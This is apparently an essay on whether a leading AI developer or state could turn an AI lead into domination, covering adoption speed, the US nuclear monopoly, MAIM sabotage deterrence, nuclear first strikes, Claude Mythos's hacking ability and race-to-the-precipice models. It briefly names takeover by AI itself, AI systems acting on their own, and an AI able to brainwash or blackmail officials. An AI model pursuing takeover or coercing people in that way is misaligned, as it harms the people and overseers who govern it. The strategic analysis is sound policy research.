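The S-curve gives a rough idea of how long the rest of AI's spread might take. A technology that will eventually reach everyone is already spreading at three-quarters of its top speed when its share is one quarter. If the share of businesses using AI were rising by five percentage points a year at that stage, it would take about 12 more years to reach 90%, and at ten points a year about six. These rates are only illustrations, and many small businesses may never need AI. But both periods are much longer than the few months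 that separate leading AI developers.

Individuals can adopt new technology much faster. In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 40% of US adults were using generative AI. But setting up an account takes minutes and needs nobody else's permission, so this kind of adoption is easier than the kind More had in mind.

Mathematics is a more serious exception, because nearly all of More's obstacles are absent there. A proof needs no laboratory or licence, and a computer can check it, so readers do not have to trust whoever wrote it. AI has produced important new results in mathematics without universities having to reorganise first.

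Mathematical institutions are now adjusting to results that have already arrived. This looks very much like Finney's social shear, because a proof can spread in days while young mathematicians plan their careers over many years.

Other sciences fit More's account better. A biologist can start using AI as quickly as a mathematician can, but still has to test its suggestions in a laboratory and wait for the results. More thought a superintelligence would have to do the same.

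### How much adoption does a leader need?

Slow adoption is a strong objection to the idea that a leader in AI could dominate by growing richer than everyone else. The leader would need its AI in use across a whole economy, which takes years, while the best open-weight models are at most about ten months behind the leading ones. Rivals would have comparable systems long before most of the benefits arrived, and by Ding's reasoning one of them might use those systems better.

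The argument from slow adoption is much weaker against a leader that needs AI for only a few purposes. The most important is AI research, where the inventor is also the first user and needs nobody's permission. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, a period in which most US businesses did not use AI. A lab that uses its own models to build better ones gets a return even if nobody else has found a use for them. Vinge saw this possibility in 1998, when he wrote that arguments about economic limits would have to consider "just who (or what)" was getting the return.

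Such a lab still depends on the wider economy for money. If companies had stopped buying AI in 2025, Anthropic could hardly have raised its spending on computing to almost $40 billion a year. But adoption only has to be wide enough to pay for the next model, or to persuade investors that it will become wide enough. So far, adoption by a minority of businesses and daily users has been enough.

Weapons can also change the balance of power without first changing the economy. The United States used atomic bombs in 1945, more than a decade before the first commercial nuclear power stations. Building the bombs took a huge industrial effort, but it did not require thousands of firms to learn how to use nuclear energy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a danger separate from takeover by the AI itself. It also names drone swarms and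 nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that might follow. A large drone swarm would require factories, testing and trained soldiers, so More's obstacles would delay it. They would matter less for an attack on computer networks, which a small team can carry out with software.

Vinge imagined the extreme case, in which two states each believe that the first to build a superhuman mind will win for good. They spy on each other with better and better technology until, in the final hours of the race, both take enormous risks. He thought this might cause human extinction, a danger that would not show up in productivity statistics.

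Slow adoption can even help an attacker. An attacker needs only one working method, but a new defence protects a country only when its hospitals, power companies and households have installed it. GLM-5.3's attacks on the Firefox browser exploited this delay in installing defences. A society that updates its software slowly leaves more targets open to whoever has the best AI.

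## Could a leader turn its advantage into control over its rivals?

A state with the best AI might be able to do its rivals great damage and still be unable to make them obey. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion of the singularity, Sandberg asked what more it would take. Some singularity scenarios, he noted, end with a "dominant technology", one that gives its first owner practically unlimited power over everyone else. He thought a technology could do this only if four things were true:

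- No other technology can stop it, and neither can simple measures such as hiding and infiltration.
- The owner is far enough ahead to prevent anyone else from developing the same technology or a competing one.
- The owner can detect anyone who tries.
- The owner is clearly willing to use the technology to dominate, even though desperate groups might hit back irrationally.

Sandberg expected superintelligence and nanotechnology to fail this test, because both would grow out of earlier research, with competing groups and early prototypes. Brown disagreed, writing in January 1999 that if engineers had automated design well before anyone built an assembler, the first military user of nanotechnology would have a few weeks' lead, enough to leave the second "hopelessly outmatched". Sandberg (1999) replied, "On what assumptions do you base these predictions?" Sandberg's own four conditions are a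 fair list of those assumptions.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

Sandberg cited the atomic bomb as a technology whose leader did not gain control over its rivals. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, a far longer lead than any AI developer has now.

The bombs were hard to stop, but the United States had very few of them. Declassified government figures put the American stockpile at nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. The officers did not expect a surrender, and they thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into Western Europe. The stockpile reached about 170 later in 1949, but by then the monopoly was ending, so the United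 States had its greatest lead when it had too few bombs to make much use of it.

The United States also failed to keep others from building the bomb. In 1946 it sought control by consent through the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted the United States to disarm first, and the plan was never adopted.

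American intelligence badly misjudged the Soviet nuclear programme. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, and an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September. On 20 September the CIA was still circulating an estimate that the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953.

Several prominent people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in 1946 that if Americans were ruthlessly realistic, they would destroy any unaligned country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. Bertrand Russell proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. Such calls continued after the monopoly ended. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for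 peace, and the administration disowned his speech.

In NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, President Truman's advisers explained why they rejected a surprise atomic attack on the Soviet Union. They estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. They also wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. NSC-68 thus gave both of the reasons later offered on the Extropians list, where Finney credited American restraint to conscience and Grant credited it to weakness.

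Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes these years as an opportunity to create a singleton. It was a poor opportunity at best, because the United States could not have forced a surrender, could not block the Soviet programme and did not know how far that programme had progressed.

Shulman (2011) drew a more useful lesson from the same history. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Spying sped up the Soviet bomb, and Britain had taken part in the Manhattan Project. Shulman argued that if an intelligence explosion sped up progress enough, gaps of this length would let the leader secure a monopoly with much less expense and loss of life than the United States would have faced. The American failure is therefore evidence about a weapon that took years to make in quantity, but a leader in AI could copy its software in minutes.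 It would still have to manufacture any drones or interceptors the software designed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival with weaker AI may still be able to stop a leader by wrecking its data centres. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that states would feel threatened by any country close to superintelligence, because it could dominate them if it controlled the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting its training runs or, in the extreme, by bombing its data centres. If every government expects this, the threat should deter them all from seeking dominance.

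Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of revenge for an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat to sabotage an AI project before its owner can use it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. They say that it works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage, because the expectation of losing its project deters a government.

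#### Where is the line, and who can see it?

A threat deters best when the other side knows what would trigger it. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line first among the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. Hendrycks has suggested that the equivalent for AI could be fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AIs design their successors. MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) objects in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that AI's contribution to research grows smoothly, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. METR's findings at Anthropic support the objection, since AI had probably already sped up the company's progress a good deal and no single event marked the change.

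Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the limit. But everyone would notice a cyberattack that shut down the American power grid, while automated research might look from outside like any other work in a busy data centre.

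AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the MAIM proposal assumes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain part of the difficulty in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's economic secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe would prefer leading states and companies to form a cartel that makes military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or watermarks.

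The MAIM proposal relies on threats to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state has to know what its rival is doing before it can threaten a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that governments will accept inspections only under pressure. They are probably right about both, but neither point explains how a state would get its first inspection.

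#### Would sabotage be enough?

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a rival. Developers keep saved copies of a model during training and can go back to one if someone corrupts the latest version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, only more slowly.

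The value of delaying a rival depends on how far behind the attacker is. If China is six months behind and sets the leading American project back by six months, it catches up. A state that is years behind gains almost nothing from the same delay. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is dangerous, and suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal from them.

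Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also argued that a government that gives up its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. Trying is worthwhile if p × V is greater than C, where V is the value of winning, p is the chance that the project survives sabotage, and C is what the government loses by trying, compared with not trying. If V is the value of world dominance and C is only 1% of V, the attempt is worthwhile at any chance of success above 1%. MIRI notes that cautious leaders might still refuse such a gamble. To deter less cautious leaders, the saboteur has to raise C by threatening targets other than the AI project, which risks a wider war.

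The reply is that MAIM would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined state. Protecting a project against sabotage costs money and slows research. A series of limited attacks would also show the state how strongly others objected before anyone took drastic action. If it pressed on and refused to negotiate, others would have better evidence of its intentions. This seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying MAIM would deter every state from trying.

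MAIM also needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, and the proposal calls for states not to harden them too much. If projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be ballistic missiles, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Yet developers have good reasons to harden their systems, if only to prevent theft of their models. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If only one side followed this advice, it would be safer from attack, and its rival would lose the main means of stopping it from seeking dominance.

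Some rivals may not want to sabotage the leader. Karl Mueller, in his contribution to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy their work and then put it to better use. A country with that plan would want to spy on American laboratories rather than destroy them, because destroying them would also destroy what it hoped to copy.

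### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Sabotage is meant to stop a leader before it has superintelligence. If it fails, the leader's rivals still have their nuclear weapons. Mitre (2025) listed five problems in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first was a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that completely disabled the enemy's ability to respond in kind. The second was a slower shift in the balance of power, where he thought that adopting AI widely would matter more than inventing it. The other three were amateurs who could build terrible weapons, AI systems that act on their own, and instability during the race.

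The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers both the wonder weapon and the shift in power too unlikely to justify an all-out race or a preventive attack. His argument also counters Aschenbrenner's view that better sensors and swarms of drones could defeat a nuclear deterrent. Fearon starts from North Korea, which has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now its few warheads make an invasion too dangerous, even for the United States with its thousands more, and enormous economic growth from AI wouldn't change that.

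A leader could escape this situation only with a first strike that destroyed practically all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped practically all of them. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores, and hit them at nearly the same moment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 targets. Its chance of destroying them all is about 13%. If AI raises the chance for each target to 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 82%, so better targeting could matter a great deal. But the attacker could not know which figure was correct, because nobody can rehearse such an attack on a real enemy. Fearon thinks this uncertainty would remain however intelligent the planner was.

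He also cites Edward Geist, who has argued that combining sensor data to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, particularly if the defender uses decoys. This argument deserves less weight than the point about testing, because a problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in the case an attacker faces.

A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, according to Fearon, because bombs do not have to arrive by missile. A threatened state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities or leave them on the seabed near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, apparently in part because of American missile defences. It is a nuclear-powered torpedo, which no missile shield would stop. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, states could keep them in large lakes such as Superior and Baikal. States could also protect their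 command systems from AI hackers by disconnecting those systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but he doubts that such an AI will exist.

Many of these countermeasures take years. A state that had to redesign its command system or hide new weapons after a rival's breakthrough might not have time. The rival would also need time to build its sensors and interceptors. The timing favours the attacker most in a cyberattack, because it needs little new hardware. Fearon doesn't know whether AI could let one side find all the flaws in its own systems while disabling its enemy's communications, but he thinks fear of hidden intrusions would make both sides less confident about starting any complicated operation.

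His argument is about invasion and coercion, but a nuclear arsenal can protect a country's territory and government without protecting its AI projects. Mueller writes that preventive attack could also appeal to a state that already had AGI and wanted to keep its advantage. He is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response. A leader might therefore use years of deniable sabotage to keep its rivals from catching up. A government seems unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a training run that failed for no obvious reason. Most countries also have no nuclear weapons of their own, so their protection depends on whether an ally would take risks for them.

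Beliefs about AI could cause a war even if Fearon is right about what it can do. Bostrom told Feynman in 1997 that a military balance need not be stable. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still strike first. One RAND exercise, in which participants discussed what the United States should do if China might reach AGI first, shows how this might happen. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants judging the first-mover advantage wanted a quick way to find out whether it would last. Their views on how long it would last affected how seriously they considered responses that could help American AI but damage stability.

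In the Kreps and colleagues volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether speed makes this worse. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows what anyone else has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage replies, in effect, that competition makes developers careless about safety and security, and that this is already visible in the industry. Kreps's case depends on openness, and a government that expects the winner to dominate everyone has little reason to be open.

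### A small test: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a real lead with obvious military uses in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave them access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software.

That June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. The practical gain in finding flaws, which an attacker must do before exploiting them, was unclear. The seven-month figure compares the model with the pace of earlier progress, so the nearest rival may have been less than seven months behind, perhaps with an unreleased model.

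Anthropic's partners used the time to find and repair weaknesses. They had about two months before the company released a similar model to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. They had about five months before anyone could download a comparable tool, GLM-5.3. That is about how long open-weight models usually take to catch up in cybersecurity.

Repairing flaws also uses up an attacker's advantage, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw once everyone has fixed it. A state seeking control over its rivals would instead have kept the model secret, collected flaws and held back its attacks until it could launch many at once.

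The episode is weak evidence about what a state would do, because Anthropic has no army, would break the law by attacking foreign networks, and would lose customers if it did. An intelligence agency with the same model could combine it with spies and its existing access to enemy systems. If an agency had secretly used such a lead, there would be no public record to study.

The episode also can't show what a much larger lead would do. Mythos Preview was some months ahead in one skill, while Mitre's wonder weapon would have to disable a great power's defences almost completely and all at once. Finding thousands of weaknesses in widely used software is useful preparation, but many of the most important systems are disconnected from the internet. No one knows whether a model several years ahead could reach them anyway.

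### Sandberg's conditions in December 2026

AI does not yet meet the requirement of being unstoppable. No existing model can protect its owner from nuclear retaliation, and the data centres that run these models are large, hot and hard to hide underground. Infiltration, one of Sandberg's simple countermeasures, also looks promising, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. Whether a future superintelligence could be stopped is unknown. Fearon gives good reasons to doubt that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, but those reasons depend partly on how much time rivals would have to adapt.

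No leader can block its competitors. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record in eight days, and open-weight models are months behind the leaders. American chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers without stopping them. This could change quickly if AI research began to accelerate by itself.

It is harder to judge whether a leader could detect its competitors. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is computing. Even with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, METR could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had accelerated. A spy agency would have to learn as much about a foreign laboratory without its cooperation. Agencies may know far more than they publish, so outsiders cannot tell how close any state is to meeting this condition.

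It is also unknown whether a leader would be willing to dominate its rivals. Finney's hope that people would hold back, and Feynman's doubt that conquest would be worthwhile, have never been tested with a leader that could win easily. Sandberg required the leader to be "clearly" willing, presumably because rivals would otherwise test its resolve. But a government that announced such intentions early would give everyone else a reason to sabotage its AI projects while they still could. A leader that meant to dominate would therefore do better to hide its plans, and its rivals might not learn of them until it was too far ahead to stop.

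## Who was expected to get there first, and who leads now?

The leader's identity partly determines whether it would want to dominate its rivals and whether it could hide that desire. A government has soldiers and spies, a listed company has shareholders to satisfy, and a few friends with a secret fortune might answer to nobody. People on the 1990s transhumanist mailing lists considered all of these possible winners, and some hoped to get there first themselves.

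### Small groups with large plans

On 25 March 1999, a subscriber posting as den Otter told the Extropians how he meant to survive the singularity. He considered any superhuman being other than himself an unacceptable threat. He wanted to delay the singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until he could upload his mind to a computer and improve it there. He thought the public would never get this technology, because a few laboratories would build expensive prototypes and the singularity would follow at once.

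Den Otter therefore advised transhumanist organisations to get as rich as possible by any practical means. He proposed a small group, bound by contract, whose members would pool their brainpower and money and upload at the same moment, so that nobody would get ahead of the others. Michael Lorrey, another subscriber, suggested screening candidates with lie detectors and making them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter answered that this would catch only bad liars, and that uploading might change even an honest person's ethics.

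Yudkowsky replied that a "HUGE ORGANIZATION" would be the first to have uploading, and would choose somebody known for altruism. If den Otter somehow got rich enough to do it alone, he wrote, "someone would get scared and nuke his laboratories", which is the same idea that MAIM proposed a quarter of a century later.

Dan Clemmensen imagined an even smaller winner. In May 1998 he thought it quite likely that a single person would start the singularity, and possible that a laboratory workgroup or even a mailing list would. When somebody teased Sandberg about his own laboratory's work, he joked that it was secret but that his text editor had begun to expand at a surprising rate.

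*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) estimated that starting work on a seed AI would cost about $100,000, and that $300,000 would be needed to be sure of lasting three years. A new institute would employ one or two programmers at first, and later a couple of dozen people, including publicists. Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought a war fought with nanotechnology could come as early as 2003. In the exchange with den Otter, he had given 2006 as the most optimistic date for his project and 2020 as the most realistic date for a seed AI to reach superintelligence.

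Yudkowsky didn't at first expect his small team to do all the work. He argued in the plan that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Volunteers would write the core program in the open, as they had with Linux, and an industry would grow up around it by selling AI as a tool for programmers. After founding the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that a private team might now manage with fewer resources. His original plan has held up better, since it took an industry to develop AI that writes and checks code, which is now a large business.

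On 29 March 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that reaching the singularity would take time, brains and money, and that money was the scarcest of the three for his side. Lyle Burkhead, who had asked the list about funding almost three years earlier, reported that nobody had answered.

In August 1997, Bostrom wrote that a lone fanatic would become dangerous only once everyone could use nanotechnology. Before that, he thought, the question was what the "big, leading institutions" would do with it.

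### How big does the group have to be?

Sandberg put the minimum somewhere between a small nation and the whole world economy because of the need for specialists. The number of possible combinations of fields grows faster than the number of fields. Ten fields make 45 pairs, while a hundred make 4,950. A small group could hire the specialists it lacks, but would become a large group by doing so.

The disagreement came up again in July 2002, when one subscriber suggested that 10,000 dedicated transhumanists with the best technology might reach the singularity sooner than a troubled society of six billion. *Re: Why most transhumanists will need to move to Mars* replied that this was extremely unlikely, because the 10,000 would first have to build a high-tech economy. The writer thought automation might help a lot in 20 or 30 years.

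Costs in 2026 support Sandberg's view. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent on computing at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. Yudkowsky's three-year budget would have paid for about four minutes of that. To raise money on that scale, Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. It raised $81.31 billion at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value at the end of the first day's trading at about $1.75 trillion.

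The largest stock market listing in history would therefore pay for about two years of computing at the third-quarter rate, and less if spending keeps growing. Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026) reports that the company also expected to sell $26 billion of shares privately to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, and Google rents out computing power and competes with Anthropic, so a leading lab's owners include its suppliers and a rival.

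Even these sums leave out much of the cost, because cloud companies build many of the data centres and rent them to the labs. Reuters, citing the Bank of England, reported in November 2026 that the largest cloud companies were on track to sell more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank was worried about the risk to the financial system.

No country can yet make the best AI chips from start to finish by itself. Nvidia designs many of them in California, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest patterns, and South Korean companies make much of the memory.

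Sandberg was therefore right about production, though the number of specialists needed is closer to the whole world economy than to a small nation. But a group can buy what specialists make instead of employing them all. Anthropic has far fewer employees than even a small nation has people, and it is at or near the front. Den Otter was right that wealth would matter a great deal, but he expected to get rich first and build afterwards, while the leading labs raised their money by showing investors what they had already built.

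A lab that buys from others depends on their willingness to keep selling. If it quarrelled with its suppliers, it could keep running the chips it had, but it would soon fall behind rivals that were still adding more. So Sandberg's minimum now limits a leader's independence more than its size. The minimum would stop mattering only if the lab's AI could build its own supply chain, and More's objections about money, cooperation and time all apply to that.

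Small teams still matter for ideas. DeepSeek spent $294,000 turning V3 into R1, almost exactly what Yudkowsky wanted for three years, though it had already spent millions on V3. Small teams also matter as users, since anyone can rent or download a model that others spent billions to develop.

Small groups may matter most inside large organisations. Sandberg asked how many people it takes to develop a technology, but fewer can decide how to use it. A handful of executives can direct a lab, and they will need the agreement of fewer employees as AI does more of the work. If a small group comes to power through AI, it is more likely to be the management of an existing company or a few officials than a club of uploaders.

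### From nanowar to a race with China

In March 2000, still arguing with den Otter, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could perfect uploading "before China initiates a nanowar or Eliezer runs a seed AI". He gave no reason for choosing China, and the other deadline was his own seed AI. He was mainly racing against a technology, whoever built it. *The Plan to Singularity* even names China as a place the project might move to if American law made its work too inconvenient.

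A race between two states became a common theme much later. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *To regulate or not* (2019) treated it as established that business and government ambitions had set off an AI race or "bidding war". In 2021 an American commission chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade.

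These documents were mostly about leadership in a broad and useful technology. In their essays from 2024 and 2025, Aschenbrenner and Amodei instead described China as a rival for superintelligence, or something close to it, in a race where whoever came second might never catch up. There is plenty of evidence that China wants to lead in AI, but it doesn't show that China is racing for superintelligence.

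Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AI that matches or surpasses humans. DeepSeek's founder has said the company aims to build human-level AI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as a goal in September 2025. Their best models are months behind the American ones, which is close enough to make the ambition credible. The Chinese government's draft controls on exporting AI know-how are weaker evidence, because a government protecting ordinary industries would have just as much reason to propose them.

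The Chinese government's own programme seems aimed at adoption rather than a decisive lead. The targets in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 include raising the use of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chinese companies also give away the weights of many of their best models, which a government that expected a decisive lead would have good reason to stop. China has about a tenth of the world's recent AI computing power, but this is weaker evidence of its intentions because American chip controls are partly responsible. A secret state project is possible, and outsiders would probably not know about it.

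There is fairly good evidence that companies in China are racing, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese state is organising a race. The state could start to do so in response to American policy, especially if the United States races because it wrongly believes China already is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy about the risks. The least cautious developer might then decide the outcome for everyone.

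### Washington and its own labs

Den Otter wrote in 2000 that government bans should be "no problem for a dedicated group". This was plausible when such a group needed only a few programmers and some rented computers, but it is much less plausible for a publicly traded company with huge data centres and thousands of customers.

The US government tested its power over the labs in June 2026. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework that would let officials examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. According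 to an October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the result was a licensing system in practice.

On 29 September, Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports that the companies promise four layers of safety checks, including audits, but face no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

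The forced withdrawal is better evidence of the government's power than the accord, because Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to resist and its models still went offline for 19 days. But a lab that cannot sell a model can still use it for research, unless the government forbids that too. The government has shown that it can keep a product from customers, but not that it could build a leading model itself or direct a company's research. So companies lead for now, though their government can interrupt them, and Bostrom's "big, leading institutions" turned out to be companies and a government that need each other.

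### A model of the race

Yudkowsky told den Otter in 1999 that if only one person could ever become a superhuman power, everyone would try to sabotage everyone else, and the result would be "a snake-pit". In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) mathematically modelled a related danger, that teams would neglect safety to win. They thanked Sandberg for his comments.

Each team in the model has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and µ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, so when µ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad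 as a disaster, which was den Otter's view.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If µ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

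With an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, teams in a two-team race choose complete safety, but teams in a five-team race choose a safety level of only 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five expects to win only one race in five, so its own recklessness seldom harms it, while cutting corners helps it to win as much as it would in a two-team race.

If the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it were any more careful, the runner-up could win by dropping all its precautions. Using the same values of e and µ in all three of the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

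| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is rarely weak. Lowering enmity reduces the risk more dependably. Halving it cuts the risk for the five ignorant teams from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects.

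The result about knowledge raises a difficulty for MAIM, which needs states to see one another's progress, and every lab can now see where it stands in public rankings. But teams in this model can respond to what they know only by adjusting their own safety, not by negotiating or punishing. In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose their speed over time, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slow pace. Knowledge of rivals may therefore be dangerous in a one-off race but useful in a long one where each side can respond to the other.

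*To regulate or not* also replaces the single choice with many rounds, in which careful developers use extra resources and move more slowly. Developers who ignore safety win if the goal is near, but if it is far away, those who match each other's caution can do well without much outside enforcement. In the basic version, the risk falls only on the developer who takes it, which fits a failed product better than a disaster for everyone.

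The 2013 model also fixes each team's capability at the start, so nobody falls behind and reacts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind leads to less safe development in an idealised race. This weakens the hope that a large American lead would make the race safer, since the country behind might take more risks. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe had earlier found conditions under which a trailing state holds back, so the effect probably depends on how hostile the rivals are and whether the follower still thinks it can win.

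In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power between research, safety and customers, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. The labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and most of the risk remains.

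Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose how strongly winning attracts labs so that they would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs race for the prize, only how strongly the prize would have to attract them if they did race that fast. If the whole transition takes less than about 13 months, no strength of attraction makes the model match the assumed speed.

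In the model, the September accord does not slow any lab down, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still make labs spend more on safety, but even if every lab used a quarter of its computing power for safety, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

Gan also finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if all of them published their discoveries immediately, since nobody could get ahead. This doesn't contradict the 2013 result, which was about knowing how strong a rival is rather than having its methods. But a government that believes it is in a race with China is unlikely to allow immediate publication, because the discoveries would also reach foreign rivals.

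## Would it be good for one power to be in charge?

If competition makes labs and governments careless about safety, a power with no competitors could be more careful. This is one of the main reasons for wanting a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. Few Extropians wanted one. Bostrom thought that whether a singleton would be good depended on what kind it was, and in 2000 Yudkowsky recommended a particular design for one.

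### Bostrom's case for and against

In November 1998 Bostrom wrote that a singleton need not be one mind. It could contain many independent people, and its goal might be to let them pursue their own goals without coercion. In his 2005 paper Bostrom argued that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by not holding back. He gave four examples:

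- Arms races are expensive even without a war, and future weapons could cause extinction.
- A race to colonise space could waste much of what the colonists reach. Bostrom relied on a model by Hanson, in which competition burns up resources that belong to nobody.
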